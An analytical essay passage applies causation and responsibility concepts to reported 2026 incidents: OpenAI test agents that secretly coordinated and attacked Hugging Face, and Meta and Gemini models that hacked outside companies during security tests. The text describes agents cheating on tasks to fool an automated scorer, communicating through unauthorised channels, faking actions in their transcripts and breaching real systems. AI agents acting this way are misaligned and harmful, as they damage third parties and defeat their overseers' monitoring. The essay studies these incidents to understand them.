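In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

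METR could use this record to establish much of what happened and why. It could identify the agent that set up the main message board, the one that first got into Hugging Face's systems and several that coordinated the others. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

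The record also provides evidence about the knowledge condition. METR reports that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they wanted to help the others. Investigators of human wrongdoing rarely have such direct evidence of what people were thinking. The evidence is still imperfect, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents in them had faked, although the fakes METR found were small tests.

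It is much less clear which individual actions made a difference. Agents had been using another message board for about five hours before the main one existed. If the main board's founder had done nothing, the others might have organised the attack there or set up a third board. That would be a case of preemption, so the founder could be a cause of the attack without passing the but-for test. The attack would probably also have gone ahead if any one of the 700 participants had stayed out, just as Mr B would have won his 11–0 election without any one voter. To calculate a participant's degree of responsibility, one would need to know how many others would have had to stay out before that participant's choice made a difference.

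A replay might help, but about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that METR could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Even with the model, investigators would have had to reproduce several days of interaction among hundreds of agents.

The case also shows why Audita's assumption about recorded channels is so hard to meet. A log of only the authorised messages would have made the agents appear to be working alone. The unauthorised messages survived because the agents had left them in a shared software store. Anyone on the board could use another agent's name, and agents did not begin signing messages to prevent this until 13 July, the last day METR studied.

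METR's report leaves open whether people at OpenAI were responsible. In early July, OpenAI investigated after agents had gained administrator access to that same software store. It paused some evaluations, replaced the store and approved a restart on 7 July. This gives some reason to think staff could have foreseen further trouble. However, METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour. Without that information, one cannot tell whether anyone neglected a duty, whatever one thinks about the agents' own responsibility. The Decoder reports that METR had already called for investigations into how training and deployment lead to such incidents.

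### Meta's explanation of its intrusion

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) describes a similar case with a much thinner public record. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed this to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside testing company. The error had given the model internet access. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement brief and vague and notes that it did not name the hacked company. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

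The misconfiguration probably passes the but-for test, since the model could not have reached the other company without internet access. The model's own actions also pass it, because internet access alone would not have produced the intrusion. In Berreby and colleagues' terms, the error enabled the intrusion and the model's actions caused it. Meta's explanation therefore covers how the model reached the internet, but not why it attacked a real company once it could. Reuters contrasts the misconfiguration with the OpenAI case, in which an agent reached the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw.

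The explanation also does not settle how to divide responsibility between Meta and Irregular. That depends on who had the duty to check the connection, whether anybody was supposed to be watching the test, and what the two companies could have foreseen. Willison (2026) later reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. If Irregular knew about those intrusions before it tested Meta's model, it had a specific reason to check for the same problem, but it is unclear from the reports when it learned of them.

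There is also no public evidence about what Meta's model believed. It may have mistaken the other company's systems for part of the exercise, like someone who presses a button without knowing that it detonates a bomb. Or it may have recognised, as many of OpenAI's agents did, that its target was outside the test. A transcript of the model's reasoning might help show which is true, but the reports don't include one.
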